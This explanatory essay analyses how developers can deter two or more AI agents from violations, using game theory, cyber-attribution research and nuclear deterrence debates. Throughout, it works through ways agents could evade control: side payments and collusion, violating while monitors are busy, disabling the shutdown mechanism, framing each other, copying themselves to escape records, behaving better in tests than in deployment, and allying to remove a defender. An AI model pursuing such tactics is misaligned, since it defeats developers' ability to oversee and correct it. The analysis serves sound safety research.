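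The priority rule changed who bears the punishment, but a joint violation still brings A and B a total of 20 against a penalty of 15. No other order would help, because they can always share the remaining 5. To rule out a profitable deal, the penalty has to exceed their joint gain of 20. At a penalty of 19, A has a net loss of 9, which B can cover from its gain of 10. At 21, A's net loss is 11, more than B has gained.

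| Defender's rule | Penalty needed if the agents can't pay each other | Penalty needed if they can |
|---|---|---|
| **Punish one at random** | more than 20 | more than 20 |
| **Punish A first** | more than 10 | more than 20 |

Announcing an order halves the penalty that the defender needs, but only if the agents can't make side payments. If A and B also earn a bonus by combining their skills, as in the earlier example where a joint violation yielded 24, the penalty must exceed 24. In general, if each agent gains *G* and the bonus is *k*, the single penalty *L* must exceed 2*G* + *k*.

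More agents make this worse. Suppose five agents gain 50 from violating together, or 10 each, and one of them, A, faces a penalty of 15. The other four can cover A's net loss of 5 by paying it just over 1.25 each. Without side payments, the same penalty would hold back all five.

The defender can't make shutdown any harsher, so it may do better to add the capacity to punish both agents. If it can impose the penalty of 15 on each, the total penalty for a joint violation is 30, which exceeds even the gain of 24. The agents would then need a bonus of more than 10 to make a deal worthwhile.

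Side payments may also be hard to arrange in practice. An agent that has been shut down can't use computing time, so B would have to offer something A wants to happen after its own shutdown. A could accept an advance payment and then comply, leaving B to be punished alone, while B could withhold a later payment and keep its 10. A defender relying on a priority rule is assuming that two AI agents couldn't hold each other to such a bargain, but whether they could is a separate question.

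### Overloading the defender, waiting and disarming it

Even without side payments, the priority rule works only if A's compliance leaves the sanction available for use against B. It does if the defender detects every violation without effort and only punishment is scarce. With AI agents, the scarce resource may instead be monitoring. Suppose a developer has one team that can review only one agent's logs each day, and the developer announces that the team will always review A's. A complies, but reviewing its logs still takes all day, so B can commit a violation undetected and gain 10.

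Choosing at random whose logs to review doesn't let the team deter both agents. It would catch each agent only half the time, short of the two-thirds chance that deterrence requires. Getting above two thirds for both would take at least a third more review capacity than the team has.

Several violations at once can also overwhelm the defender. If A runs as three copies and each commits a violation worth 10 to A, A gains 30 in total, so a single penalty of 15 no longer deters A, even though A is first on the list. Once the defender is occupied with A, B can commit a violation without being penalized. The penalty would have to grow with the number of violations to prevent this.

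B may also do better by waiting until the defender is busy with A. Suppose A violates one day in ten, whatever the defender threatens, and dealing with A keeps the defender busy for the rest of that day. If B can't tell which days those are, a violation is worth 10 − 13.5 = −3.5 on average, so B complies. If B can see when the defender is busy, it complies on the other nine days and gains 10 on the tenth. The defender should therefore announce the order in which it will punish agents but hide when it is busy. This limits the earlier advice about telling agents where they stand. The defender can encourage B to comply by telling it that A has complied, but revealing that A is being punished invites B to violate.

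An attack on the means of punishment threatens the scheme more directly. Suppose a violation has probability *h* of leaving the defender unable to punish, for instance because the agent takes over the account that controls shutdown. Violating alone is then worth 10 − 15(1 − *h*) to A, so if *h* exceeds one third, A violates even when it is at the top of the list.

Harsher penalties help only up to a point. A penalty of 25 would make a joint violation worth 20 unprofitable, even with side payments. But if the agents together have more than a one in five chance of disabling the sanction, the violation becomes profitable again. Both also benefit from disabling the sanction, because it restrains them both. Keeping the controls out of both agents' reach therefore does more for deterrence than it might seem.

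### Deterring two nuclear powers

The United States has faced a version of this problem with Russia and China. Its 2018 National Defense Strategy called for forces that could defeat one major power while deterring opportunistic aggression elsewhere. Such aggression is like B waiting to act until the defender is busy with A. In October 2023, the Strategic Posture Commission, a bipartisan panel created by Congress, concluded that the country would soon face two nuclear peers for the first time and had to prepare for both to attack at once, whether by agreement or opportunism. It thought the planned modernisation of US nuclear forces was necessary but insufficient. It also warned that the United States would have to rely more on nuclear weapons if its conventional forces couldn't handle two wars.

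The defence analyst Andrew Krepinevich argued in *Foreign Affairs* in 2022 that three comparable nuclear powers would be less stable than two. Two rivals can both accept parity, but three states can't each match the combined forces of the other two. New START, the last treaty limiting US and Russian long-range nuclear forces, allowed each country 1,550 deployed strategic warheads under its counting rules. If China reached the same number, each of the three would face 3,100 warheads. If the United States then built up to 3,100, Russia and China would each face 4,650.

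Critics reply that deterrence doesn't require parity. Charles Glaser, James Acton and Steve Fetter argued in *Foreign Affairs* in 2023 that the existing US arsenal could deter both countries. In their view, deterrence depends on how much damage the United States could do after suffering an attack, and enough of its weapons would survive, many of them on submarines, to devastate both. Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, likewise said in June 2023 that the country didn't need to outnumber its competitors combined.

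Much of this disagreement is about what the weapons are for. If the United States wants to be able to destroy Chinese missiles before launch, every new Chinese silo adds a target. For example, assigning two warheads to each of 300 new silos would take 600, more than a third of the New START limit. If the United States only needs to threaten unacceptable damage in retaliation, the new silos add very little to the number of warheads it needs. Glaser, Acton and Fetter would give up targeting the other side's nuclear forces. Supporters of a larger arsenal reply that a threat to destroy cities is less believable, especially on behalf of an ally, and that being able to limit the damage from an attack makes US commitments more convincing.

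In the terms of the numerical game, the critics think the defender can already punish both opponents. The penalty is also enormous compared with the gain. Russia could hardly compensate China for a nuclear attack, so there is little danger of a side payment like the one that defeated the priority rule. Chassang and colleagues point out more generally that arbitrarily high punishments can make up for very limited enforcement. But imposing a penalty that large would also hurt the defender, and its opponents may doubt that it would follow through. A developer's threat to retrain one of two agents is easier to believe, but the penalty may be small enough for the agents to accept.

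The debate has moved towards larger forces but isn't settled. In 2024 the Biden administration directed US planners to deter Russia, China and North Korea simultaneously, but said this didn't yet require a bigger arsenal. The Pentagon estimated in late 2025 that China had a little over 600 warheads and was on course for more than 1,000 by 2030, still well short of the American and Russian totals. New START expired in February 2026 without a replacement. This left the United States legally free to put stored warheads back on its existing missiles, which the commission had urged it to prepare to do.

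## What if the defender cannot tell which agent acted?

A priority rule only helps a defender that knows which agent broke it. If a file is leaked and both agents had access to it, the defender may have to guess. Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky (2020), in *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution*, modelled this problem with cyberattacks between states in mind. Their model allows any number of attackers, but two are enough to show how it works.

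### The model with two attackers

At random, either A, B or neither gets an opportunity to attack, and an attacker that gets one decides whether to use it. The defender then sees a signal, which stands for all its evidence about whether an attack happened and who did it, such as the location of the servers or the style of the code. One signal means "business as usual", and the defender does nothing when it sees that. After any other signal, the defender can punish A, B, both or neither.

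An attacker gains *x* from an attack, which it keeps whatever happens next, and loses 1 if punished. The agent in the earlier numerical game, which gains 10 from attacking and loses 15 if punished, would have an *x* of two thirds. Only the attacker knows its exact *x*, but the defender knows how likely each value is. The defender loses *K* when attacked. It wins back *y*, which is less than *K*, by punishing the guilty agent, but loses a further 1 − *y* by punishing an innocent one. The defender is therefore willing to punish any agent it knows is guilty. Baliga and colleagues set aside empty threats to study the problem of evidence alone.

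Misleading evidence can cause the defender to raise a false alarm, miss an attack or blame the wrong attacker. In 2018, the Democratic National Committee reported an apparent Russian attempt to hack its voter database that turned out to be a test by hackers working for the party's Michigan branch. Iran blamed faulty parts, poor engineering or sabotage while the Stuxnet worm was damaging its centrifuges. In 1998, US investigators at first blamed Iraq for attacks on military computers that three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel had carried out.

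Suppose the defender thinks A is guilty with probability *β*. Punishing A is then worth *y* − (1 − *β*) on average, so the defender punishes A if *β* exceeds 1 − *y*. If *y* is one quarter, the defender must be more than 75 percent sure. A attacks if *x* exceeds *p* − *q*, the amount by which attacking raises its chance of punishment. This is the earlier condition for deterrence, with the gain measured as a fraction of the penalty.

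In an earlier example, which assumed that one of the agents had committed a violation, guessing at random left *p* − *q* at zero. In this model, there is no attack if A passes up an opportunity, so *q* reflects only false alarms. The defender may still punish A for B's attacks at other times, but A can't prevent that by complying, so it doesn't affect A's decision. If there are no false alarms and the defender punishes one of two equally likely suspects at random, *p* − *q* is one half. That is enough to deter an agent with an *x* of 0.4, but not one with an *x* of two thirds.

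### How one agent hides behind the other

Suppose the evidence shows that an attack happened but fits A and B equally well. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, the probability that each agent is responsible equals its share of past attacks. If they attack equally often, each probability is one half. If A attacks twice as often as B, the probability for A rises to two thirds and for B falls to one third. B hasn't changed its behaviour, but its next attack is now less likely to be punished, so it has reason to attack in situations where it would have held back before.

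Suppose A and B get chances to attack equally often, the penalty is 15, and the gain from an attack is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 15. The defender notices every attack, has no false alarms, and punishes one agent for each attack, choosing between them with probability proportional to suspicion. At first the agents are equally suspect, so each expects a penalty of 7.5 for an attack and attacks only when the gain is larger, which is on half its chances.

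Now suppose A's opportunities become more valuable, so that A would gain more than 9 from 90 percent of them. In the new equilibrium, A attacks on 90 percent of its opportunities and B on 60 percent. A then commits 0.9/1.5 = 60 percent of the attacks, so an attack brings A an expected penalty of 9 and B an expected penalty of 6. Each agent attacks when its gain would exceed its expected penalty, which happens on 90 percent of A's opportunities and 60 percent of B's. B attacks more because A does, even though B's gains haven't changed and it doesn't care what happens to A.

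Baliga and colleagues prove a general result that if one attacker's gains rise, no attacker attacks less, and the others generally attack more. In Kellogg Insight's *How Governments Can Better Defend Themselves Against Cyberattacks* (2018), Baliga says that if the United States suspects Russia of most attacks, China or even France could attack the United States and expect Russia to be blamed.

A defender therefore can't ignore the less aggressive agent. If it blamed A for everything, B could attack with impunity.

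### Why there is only one equilibrium

The parking example had two equilibria because more violators meant less risk for each. Here, the agents can't protect each other simply by both attacking more, because the defender's suspicion of each agent depends on how often it attacks relative to the other. If both double their attacks and there are no false alarms, each remains as suspect as before. If false alarms are possible, both become more suspect, since an alarm is now more likely to be real.

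The proof that there is only one equilibrium relies on the fact that an agent becomes more suspect when its attack rate rises by a larger proportion than the other's. Suppose there were two equilibria, and A's attack rate rose by a larger proportion than B's from the first to the second. A would be more suspect in the second and would face more punishment for an attack, so it should attack less. This contradicts the assumption that it attacks more.

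So the agents can't end up in a worse equilibrium just because each expects the other to attack, and a temporary crackdown can't move them to a better one. Their behaviour will change only if something else does, such as their gains, the quality of the evidence or the defender's willingness to punish. This assumes that the defender can punish both agents if both violate at once. If it can punish only one, the two equilibria of the original game return.

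### When better evidence strengthens or weakens deterrence

In this model, the defender always benefits from fewer false alarms. It also always benefits from noticing more attacks, provided that it can identify the attackers in the newly noticed cases, or that its ability to identify attackers stays the same across all cases.

The defender can be better off missing an attack than misidentifying the attacker. Suppose some of A's attacks leave evidence too ambiguous to justify punishing A. Detecting those attacks does not deter A, but it makes the same kind of evidence less convincing when B attacks, because A could have produced it.

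Baliga and colleagues give an example with two potential attackers, A and B. There are three equally likely cases: only A has an opportunity to attack, only B does, or neither does. A's gain from an attack equals the full penalty with 80 percent probability and half the penalty otherwise. B's gain equals the full penalty with 50 percent probability and a quarter of the penalty otherwise. The defender punishes only if it is more than 75 percent sure who attacked.

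At first, a third of A's attacks go unnoticed and two thirds leave clue 1. B's attacks are equally likely to go unnoticed, leave clue 1 or leave clue 2. A attacks on 80 percent of its opportunities and B on 50 percent. If the defender sees clue 1, the probability that A attacked is therefore 16/21, or 76 percent, which is just high enough to punish A. Clue 2 can come only from B. The threat of punishment after either clue deters the less valuable attacks.

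Then the defender learns to notice the attacks by A that it used to miss, but these now leave clue 2. At the old attack rates, the probability that clue 2 came from B is only 5/13, or 38 percent, so the defender stops punishing B. B then attacks at every opportunity, which lowers the probability that clue 1 came from A to 8/13, or 62 percent. The defender stops punishing A too, and both agents attack at every opportunity, even though the defender now notices every attack by A.

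Better evidence can weaken deterrence with a single attacker too. Suppose a weak alarm goes off after 75 percent of an agent's violations and 25 percent of the time when the agent complies. A violation is worth a third of the penalty, and *y* is one half. In equilibrium, the agent violates on a quarter of its opportunities and the defender acts on two thirds of the alarms. Then the defender discovers a snippet of code that appears in a quarter of violations and never when the agent complies. An alarm without the snippet is now more likely to be false, so the defender acts on only a third of such alarms, and the agent's violation rate rises to one third.

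The defender could ignore the snippet and treat every alarm as before. But once it sees an alarm without the snippet, it has less reason to punish, and the agent knows this. A developer that gets better at identifying its agents' work may need to decide in advance how it will respond when the mark is missing.

Adding a milder penalty can cause a similar problem. If it is less harmful to impose by mistake, the defender may use it in doubtful cases where it would previously have used the harsh one. This is a drawback of starting with an hour's loss of network access, which gives a developer an easy response whenever it is unsure whom to blame. In the model, adding a harsher penalty always strengthens deterrence.

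### When it pays to frame the other agent

In a false-flag attack, the attacker makes someone else appear responsible. According to US authorities, Russian military intelligence used North Korean internet addresses when it attacked the opening ceremony of the 2018 Winter Olympics. North Korea was already a plausible suspect because of its earlier hack of Sony Pictures.

Baliga and colleagues study who gets framed by extending their model so that one attacker can imitate the others. Other things being equal, this attacker prefers to imitate attackers that are aggressive, easy to imitate, easy to detect and easy to identify. The last two traits help the imitator because, if an attacker's own attacks reliably leave its signature, the signature is strong evidence against that attacker and the imitator attracts little suspicion.

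Suppose B commits 40 violations in a year, 36 of which carry its signature, while A commits 10 and fakes B's signature every time. A is then responsible for 10 of the 46 signed violations, or 22 percent. If B commits only five violations a year and the same proportion carry its signature, A is responsible for 10 of an average of 14.5 signed violations, or 69 percent. A defender who knows that A can fake the signature should then suspect A, so framing works poorly if B rarely misbehaves.

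The possibility of framing also gives B an excuse. In the early 2000s, hackers stole large amounts of US military and space data through computers in China. Since outsiders could have used those computers, US officials couldn't be sure that the Chinese government was responsible, and they did not retaliate. Similarly, an AI agent whose credentials were stolen once could blame every later violation on someone else using them.

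### Committing to a response in advance

So far we have assumed that the defender decides whom to punish only after an attack, when it is too late to deter that attack. A defender that can commit in advance will promise to punish more severely after some signals than it would later want to. Baliga and colleagues prove that no attacker attacks more often under the best such commitment than without one.

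Punishing more often after every signal would be a mistake. In another of their examples, there is one attacker, and the signal is either weak or strong. The weak signal is equally likely with or without an attack, so punishing after it raises *p* and *q* by the same amount and deters nothing. Without commitment, the defender punishes half the time after either signal, and the attacker uses every opportunity. If the defender can commit, it punishes 75 percent of the time after the strong signal and never after the weak one, and the attacker uses only half its opportunities. Baliga tells Kellogg Insight that a defender may do better to hold back when the evidence is unclear, because others could exploit a promise of certain retaliation.

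A defender can advertise its strength without committing to use it. *Cyber Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution and Unverifiable Signaling* (Welburn, Grana and Schwindt, 2022) models a single attacker and finds that a defender's signals about its capacity to retaliate can deter an attack. But in another equilibrium, the signals benefit the defender by luring the attacker into attacking more.

A defender that can commit should concentrate on the agent it is most able to deter, even if the other is more aggressive. Suppose *p* − *q* is one half for both agents, so a violation adds 7.5 to each agent's expected penalty. A gains 30 from every violation and B gains 9. Even certain punishment would leave A with a net gain of 15, whereas raising B's *p* − *q* just above 0.6 would deter B. More generally, extra punishment is most useful when the agent's gain is close to the expected penalty and the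 evidence identifies that agent clearly. The same reasoning favoured putting the more responsive agent first under a priority rule. Once B has stopped, A is still undeterred, but the defender knows that nearly all the remaining violations are A's and can tell which agent to contain.

### Shared tools, copies and side deals

A developer has one large advantage over a state facing foreign hackers: it can decide what evidence its agents will leave. For example, it can give each agent its own credentials and log. But the model also assumes that the defender knows how often each attacker tends to attack. A developer can estimate this by testing its agents many times, though an agent that behaves better in tests than in deployment would make its estimated rate too low and shift suspicion to the other agent.

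If A lends B its tools, B's violations will look more like A's. Imitation can have the same effect. In *Synthetic APTs*, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2026), most of whom work for a cybersecurity company, had agents running on one AI model imitate five known hacking groups. They found that the agents' early steps looked alike whichever group they were imitating. A defender that stops such an attack early may therefore have little evidence of who was behind it.

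One agent's violation may also make the other's easier, for instance by switching off a log that would have recorded both. The model excludes such direct effects. If they are strong, the proof that there is only one equilibrium no longer applies, and each agent might commit a violation only because it expects the other to.

Side deals between the agents can help the defender. Suppose A could gain 10 from a violation, after which the defender would impose a penalty of 15 on one agent chosen at random. Each agent would expect to lose 7.5, so A would go ahead if there were no deal. But B gains nothing from the violation, so it would pay A up to 7.5 to comply, and A would accept anything above 2.5. They can agree on a payment that prevents the violation because together they would lose 15 for a gain of 10.

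An agent with little to lose could also defeat the threat by agreeing to take the blame in return for compensation. Suppose the developer will soon retire A, so A would lose only 3 if punished. B can commit a violation worth 10, leave evidence that points to A, and give A something worth between 3 and 10. A priority rule would not help, because the developer would think it had punished the right agent.

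It is harder even to list the suspects when agents can copy themselves. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) describes a hypothetical household assistant that tries to improve an internet connection by creating 17 copies of itself and consulting AI systems from several other companies. Months later, investigators find that one or more of these systems used a defence contractor's network without permission. Some of the systems no longer exist, and nobody can say which one made the decision or whether the copies count as one agent or many.

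They distinguish "thin" identity, which connects an AI's action to a responsible person, much as banks have to know who their customers are, from "thick" identity, which picks out a lasting unit with its own coherent goals. Deterring an AI requires thick identity, because sanctioning the wrong AI does not deter the one that caused the harm.

Suppose ten copies of A share a goal, B is a separate agent, and the evidence fits all eleven equally well. If the defender counts eleven suspects, each is 9 percent likely to be guilty, and a defender that needs 75 percent certainty will punish none. If it treats the copies of A as one agent, that agent is 91 percent likely to be guilty. But if each copy instead cares only about its own task, punishing all ten copies would harm nine or ten innocent agents.

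An agent can also escape its record by copying itself. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) points out that people find it hard to change their bodies and relationships to avoid a sanction, whereas an AI agent could clone itself and obtain new credentials. In the two-attacker model, a long record of violations makes A the more likely suspect, but a copy under a new name would start without that record. The defender would need to know where each copy came from, but *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes that an agent can currently create others without registering them or recording the authority under which they act.

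Arbel and colleagues propose the A-corp, a legal entity that AI systems would run and people would own. It would hold the money and computing power its AIs need, and each official action would carry a digital certificate. The AIs in charge would have reason to share control only with AIs that have the same goals, since a careless choice could cost them their resources. If this works, a court would have a stable target with something to lose. The scheme would not help much against an agent that commits a violation secretly and without the certificate, as a capable agent trying to avoid attribution would.

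### Punishing both

A defender that can't tell which agent is guilty, but can punish both, may be tempted to punish both. Dillbary and Miceli show in *Of Sinners & Scapegoats* that courts and police often face this choice. In a 1999 assault case in Michigan, DNA evidence pointed to identical twins, and both remained free because investigators couldn't tell which was guilty. After protests in Washington in January 2017, police arrested more than 200 people, including journalists and medics, although only a handful had broken windows. By 2018 prosecutors had dropped all the remaining charges.

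Dillbary and Miceli say they are not arguing for collective punishment. In their analysis, an enforcer that spends nothing on punishment and ignores the harm to innocent people has no reason to look for the culprit, as long as it can make the penalty large enough. If it can't make the penalty large enough, punishing a group helps preserve deterrence. A developer could easily be in this position, because pausing two agents may take less effort than investigating, and shutdown can't be made more severe.

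In the numerical game, suppose the defender learns only whether a violation happened, and punishes both agents if there was a violation. A's payoff is again listed first.

| | B complies | B violates |
|---|---|---|
| **A complies** | 0, 0 | −15, −5 |
| **A violates** | −5, −15 | −5, −5 |

Punishing both agents deters an agent that expects the other to comply. As before, it also rules out a profitable side deal unless acting together brings a large bonus.

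But each agent is now punished for the other's violations, which weakens its own reason to comply. If A expects B to violate with probability *r*, A loses 15*r* on average by complying and 5 for certain by violating. A therefore violates if *r* is greater than one third, whereas in the original game *r* had to exceed two thirds. Collective punishment makes violation less profitable for the pair, but it also means that less mistrust is enough to make them violate.

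An innocent agent may instead try to restrain the other. Suppose B is sure that A is about to commit a violation. If B does nothing, it loses 15. If it joins in, it gains 10 and faces the same punishment, so it loses only 5. B will therefore stop A only if it would lose less than 5 by doing so, for instance in computing time or delay to its own task.

B's third option is to join A and help hide the evidence. If stopping A lowers B's payoff by 2, B does better by joining once the chance of hiding the violation exceeds one in five. Dillbary and Miceli report a similar result from Dillbary's earlier work on civil cases, where making a group liable can lead people who know the culprit to lie or collude, and can even encourage them to do harm themselves. B also has no reason to report A if the defender will still punish both, so the defender would at least have to spare an agent that tells the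 truth.

Collective responsibility works better if the members know each other well and can choose their partners. Dillbary and Miceli describe how Grameen Bank lent to villagers who formed their own small groups and guaranteed one another's loans. The villagers could judge who was creditworthy, which the bank could not do. Two AI agents don't choose each other, and B may be unable to see what A is doing. If a developer isolates the agents to prevent collusion, B can't notice or stop A's violation but still faces punishment for it.

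## When do two rivals gain by helping each other against a third party?

Most of the side deals discussed so far need some trust. An agent that takes the blame for the other, or leaves itself exposed to the only sanction, has to rely on the other to compensate it. But an agent can gain by helping its rival even if it expects nothing in return, because the help may draw the defender's attention away from the helper.

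### A gift that helps the giver

Kovenock and Roberson (2008), in *Coalitional Colonel Blotto Games with application to the economics of alliances*, showed that two rivals can gain this way. They used a Colonel Blotto game, a standard model of conflict in which two sides divide limited budgets among several contests, and whichever side commits more to a contest wins it. In their version, one defender fights agent A over one set of contests and agent B over another. A and B never fight each other, and neither cares how the other does. Before the fighting starts, one agent may give the other part of its budget. The defender sees the gift and then divides its own budget between the fights against A and B.

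For example, A might try to get into a company's email system while B tries to get into its code. Each agent's budget would be the computing time it can use, and the company would have to divide its security staff between the two attacks.

Shah and Marden (2026), in *Alliance Mechanisms in General Lotto Games*, use a close variant, the General Lotto game, in which each side only has to keep within its budget on average. Suppose an agent has a budget of *X*, its contests are worth *V* in total, and the defender spends *D* against it. If both sides play as well as they can, the agent expects to win:

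- *V* × *X*/(2*D*) if *X* is no larger than *D*
- *V* × (1 − *D*/(2*X*)) if *X* is larger than *D*

With equal budgets, each side wins half the value. An agent with half the defender's budget still wins a quarter, because both sides allocate their budgets unpredictably and the defender can't be strong everywhere.

In Shah and Marden's example, A's contests are worth 12 and B's are worth 10. A has a budget of 0.4, B has 1.6 and the defender has 1. The defender spends first where each unit wins the most. Against B, who outspends it, each unit wins 10/(2 × 1.6) = 3.125. Each unit wins more against A at first, but the return falls once the defender outspends A. The two returns are equal when the defender has spent about 0.88 against A, so it spends the remaining 0.12 against B. A then wins about 2.74 and B about 9.61.

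Now suppose B gives A 0.1. This makes A harder to beat, so the defender has reason to spend more against it. The table shows the results of this gift and of a much larger one.

| | No gift | B gives 0.1 | B gives 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Defender spends against A** | 0.88 | 0.95 | 1 |
| **Defender spends against B** | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0 |
| **A wins** | 2.74 | 3.16 | 6 |
| **B wins** | 9.61 | 9.83 | 10 |
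| **Defender wins** | 9.65 | 9.01 | 6 |

B is better off with less because the defender has moved most of its remaining effort away from B. Once B has given about 0.19, the defender stops fighting B, and B wins all its contests. Giving more doesn't help B, though at first it doesn't hurt B either.

The gift comes first, and then each agent fights for itself, so neither has to promise anything. Kovenock and Roberson call this a self-enforcing alliance. It lets two agents cooperate even if they could never hold each other to a deal.

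The paper suggests that its model may help explain American aid to the Soviet Union after Germany invaded it in 1941. Estimates of the aid range from $9 billion to $11 billion over four years, and some historical accounts support the view that the United States expected no repayment. Germany, like the defender in the model, could move forces between two fronts. The case fits the model, but that doesn't show that the United States gave the aid to draw German forces east.

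### Why the defender's reaction matters

The gift benefits B only if the defender reacts to it. If the defender kept spending 0.88 against A and 0.12 against B, giving away 0.1 would lower B's winnings from 9.61 to 9.59. Kovenock and Roberson point out that, in general, the giver can't gain from a gift if the defender can't adjust to it.

A defender could therefore discourage gifts by committing to a fixed division of its effort. It would lose nothing by doing so as long as no gift took place. But if B gave the 0.1 anyway, the defender would win 9.01 by adjusting the division and only 8.99 by keeping it, so it would be tempted to adjust. The difference is small here, which should make the commitment easier to keep.

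The gift also has to be visible and hard to reverse. Kovenock and Roberson argue that a transfer is a believable commitment because both parties must cooperate to undo it. If B lends A computing time that it can take back whenever it likes, the defender has less reason to move its staff. A developer that monitors transfers between its agents without preventing them may make the transfers more worthwhile. It would do better to block them or penalise the giver. In this example, B can never gain more than 0.39 from a gift, because it already wins nearly everything, so even a mild penalty would deter it. A gains much more and could compensate B for the penalty, but the two would then need a deal.

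### Gifts, swaps and standing aside

Gifts of budget don't always help both agents. Let *a* and *b* be the budgets of A and B, measured against a defender's budget of 1, and let *v* and *w* be the values of their contests. Suppose the defender outspends A but not B, as in the example. By Kovenock and Roberson's result, a gift from B to A can then benefit both if and only if

*a* + *b* > 2√(*wa*/(*vb*)).

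In the example, the left side is 2 and the right side is about 0.91. If the defender outspends both agents, the condition becomes

1 − *a*/*b* > 2√(*wa*/(*vb*)).

If the two sets of contests are equally valuable, this second condition requires B's budget to be more than 5.8 times A's. A defender with plenty of resources therefore has to worry only about gifts between agents with very unequal budgets. In both cases, the giver is the agent with the larger budget.

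Whether a gift helps both rivals also depends on the value of their contests. Shah and Marden (2024), in *Battlefield Transfers in Coalitional Blotto Games*, compare two games in which A has a budget of 0.6 and B has 1. If A's contests are worth 1.2 and B's are worth 1, some gifts of budget from B to A benefit both. If A's are worth 1 and B's are worth 1.2, no gift does, because the defender has less to win by shifting effort to A's contests. B then can't draw away enough of the defender's effort to make up for the budget it gives up.

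An agent can also help its rival through a contest transfer, in which it stops competing for some of its contests and leaves them to the rival, as when a political party doesn't run in certain districts. In the 2026 example, suppose A leaves B contests worth 1, so that each agent has contests worth 11. The defender then reduces its spending against A from 0.88 to 0.8. A's winnings rise very slightly, from 2.74 to 2.75, although it is competing for less, and B's rise from 9.61 to 10.31. Contest transfers benefit both agents only in some games, and only some of those games also allow a mutually beneficial gift of budget.

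Agents have many more opportunities to help each other when they can transfer both budget and contests at once. If B gives A 0.1 in budget and A leaves B contests worth 1, A wins about 3.18 and B about 10.51. Shah and Marden prove that some joint transfer of this kind benefits both agents in almost every game. The exceptions are borderline cases, such as when the agents' budgets are already in proportion to the value of their contests and together at least match the defender's.

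Fixing how the defender divides its effort would not prevent such a swap. If the defender's effort were still split into 0.88 and 0.12, the same exchange would give A 3.14 and B 10.55. Each agent gives up something worth more to the other, so both gain even without diverting the defender. But the model treats the transfer as binding, which assumes that each agent does its part. Two AI agents would have to make sure that B handed over the computing time and that A stopped competing.

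Shah and Marden show that if A and B care only about their combined winnings, the best gift of budget, the best contest transfer and the best combination of the two all give the same total. In the example, this total is 16.5, up from 12.35, and B could reach it by giving A about 0.69. At exactly that point, however, the defender does equally well by attacking either agent, and if it attacked B, it could reduce B's winnings to 5. B would have little reason to take this risk unless A could guarantee B a share of A's winnings.

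Kovenock and Roberson find that agents who can make binding agreements to share their winnings will transfer resources in almost every game. So agents who can't make such agreements can still cooperate, but giving budget to each other is worthwhile in fewer situations.

Part of a gift may be lost in the transfer. For instance, computing time that suits B's work might be worth less to A. Shah, Paarporn and Marden (2024), in *Inefficient Alliance Formation in Coalitional Blotto Games*, show that in some games gifts can benefit both agents however large the loss, as long as some of the gift arrives. In one of their examples, A has a budget of 0.5 and contests worth 1, while B has a budget of 1.5 and contests worth 1.2. By their formula, both gain only if A receives at least about 51 percent of what B gives up. A developer might therefore prevent some gifts by making its agents' tools and resources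 less compatible.

The assumption that the larger commitment always wins a contest may also seem unrealistic. Rietzke and Roberson (2013), in *The robustness of 'enemy-of-my-enemy-is-my-friend' alliances*, compare this rule with one under which spending more only improves the chance of winning, as in a lottery. If agents can make binding agreements, they transfer the same amounts under both rules. Otherwise, the transfers match in only some of the games, so the exact conditions for a gift should be treated as approximate.

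The models also assume that everyone knows everyone else's budget and what each contest is worth. An AI agent might know much less about a developer's security staff, so it could give resources away without getting the reaction it hoped for.

### Dividing the gains after victory

In these games, the defender always survives and the agents never fight each other. If they might remove the defender altogether, B has another reason to be careful with gifts. Suppose that A and B would then fight over all the contests, worth 22, with their remaining budgets. With 1.6 against A's 0.4, B would expect to win 19.25. After giving A 0.1, it would expect only 18.33. The gift raises B's expected winnings against the defender by about 0.22 but lowers them in the later fight by about 0.92, so it is worthwhile only if B thinks the chance of that fight is below about one in four.

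A simpler example shows how the prospect of a later fight can prevent an alliance. Suppose A controls 40 percent of some resource, B controls 25 percent and the defender controls 35 percent. Together, A and B are certain to defeat the defender without losing anything. They would then fight each other over the whole resource. A would win that fight with probability 0.7, and each of them would lose the equivalent of 10 percent of the resource by fighting.

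A expects 70 − 10 = 60 from this, more than its present 40. B expects 30 − 10 = 20, less than its present 25, so it refuses to join even though the two would have 35 more to share.

Any division that left A with more than 40 and B with more than 25 would be better for both than leaving the defender in place. A could promise B 30, for instance, but B needs a reason to believe the promise. Once the defender has gone, B can get only 20 by fighting, so A can offer it 21 and expect it to accept. This is a form of the commitment problem that Goldstein described between humans and an AI that is growing stronger. Here the problem arises even if A doesn't grow, because removing the defender leaves B alone with a stronger rival.

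B has some bargaining power because A would also like to avoid the fight. Fighting would waste 20 in total, so they could agree on any division that gave B between 20 and 40. If B could secure more than a quarter of the 20 saved, it would end up with more than 25 and would have reason to join at the start. B's refusal therefore depends on A being able to dictate terms, or on the two being unable to settle. A defender that relies on the agents' fear of each other is assuming that they would bargain badly after its defeat and that A cannot bind itself in advance by technical means.

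The risk of failure gives both agents another reason not to attack. Suppose they lose everything if their attack on the defender fails. They already hold 65 between them, so an attack must have more than a 65 percent chance of success before any division of the 100 could make it worthwhile for both. At 80 percent, A would have to promise B more than 25/0.8 = 31.25. A defender can therefore prevent the alliance without making itself unbeatable, because lowering the chance of success also raises the share B will demand from A.

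### Balances between three powers

Political scientists have studied the same problem between states. Emerson Niou and Peter Ordeshook's 1986 article *A Theory of the Balance of Power in International Systems* starts from the rule that any group holding more than half of all resources can take everything from the rest. If three parties hold 40, 35 and 25 percent, any two of them can destroy the third.

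After defeating the defender, A and B may be a danger to each other. If they divide the defender's 35 so that one of them has more than 50, that agent can destroy the other. Both are safe only if A takes 10 and B takes 25, which leaves each with exactly half. An agent that expected to miss this split even slightly would prefer to leave the defender in place.

The defender can also protect itself by giving A 10 before anyone attacks. A then has 50, while B and the defender have 25 each. B and the defender can't beat A, because together they hold only half. B won't help A destroy the defender unless B gets all 25 of the defender's remaining resources, since anything less would leave A with a majority. A would therefore gain nothing by attacking. The transfer gives A, without a fight, as much as it could safely have won from the defender with B's help.

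R. Harrison Wagner's *The Theory of Games and the Balance of Power*, also from 1986, studied states that act separately and can't make binding agreements. He found that systems of two to five states could be stable, and that three was in one sense the most stable number. On this view, a third party with two dangerous neighbours can be safer than you would expect from counting its enemies.

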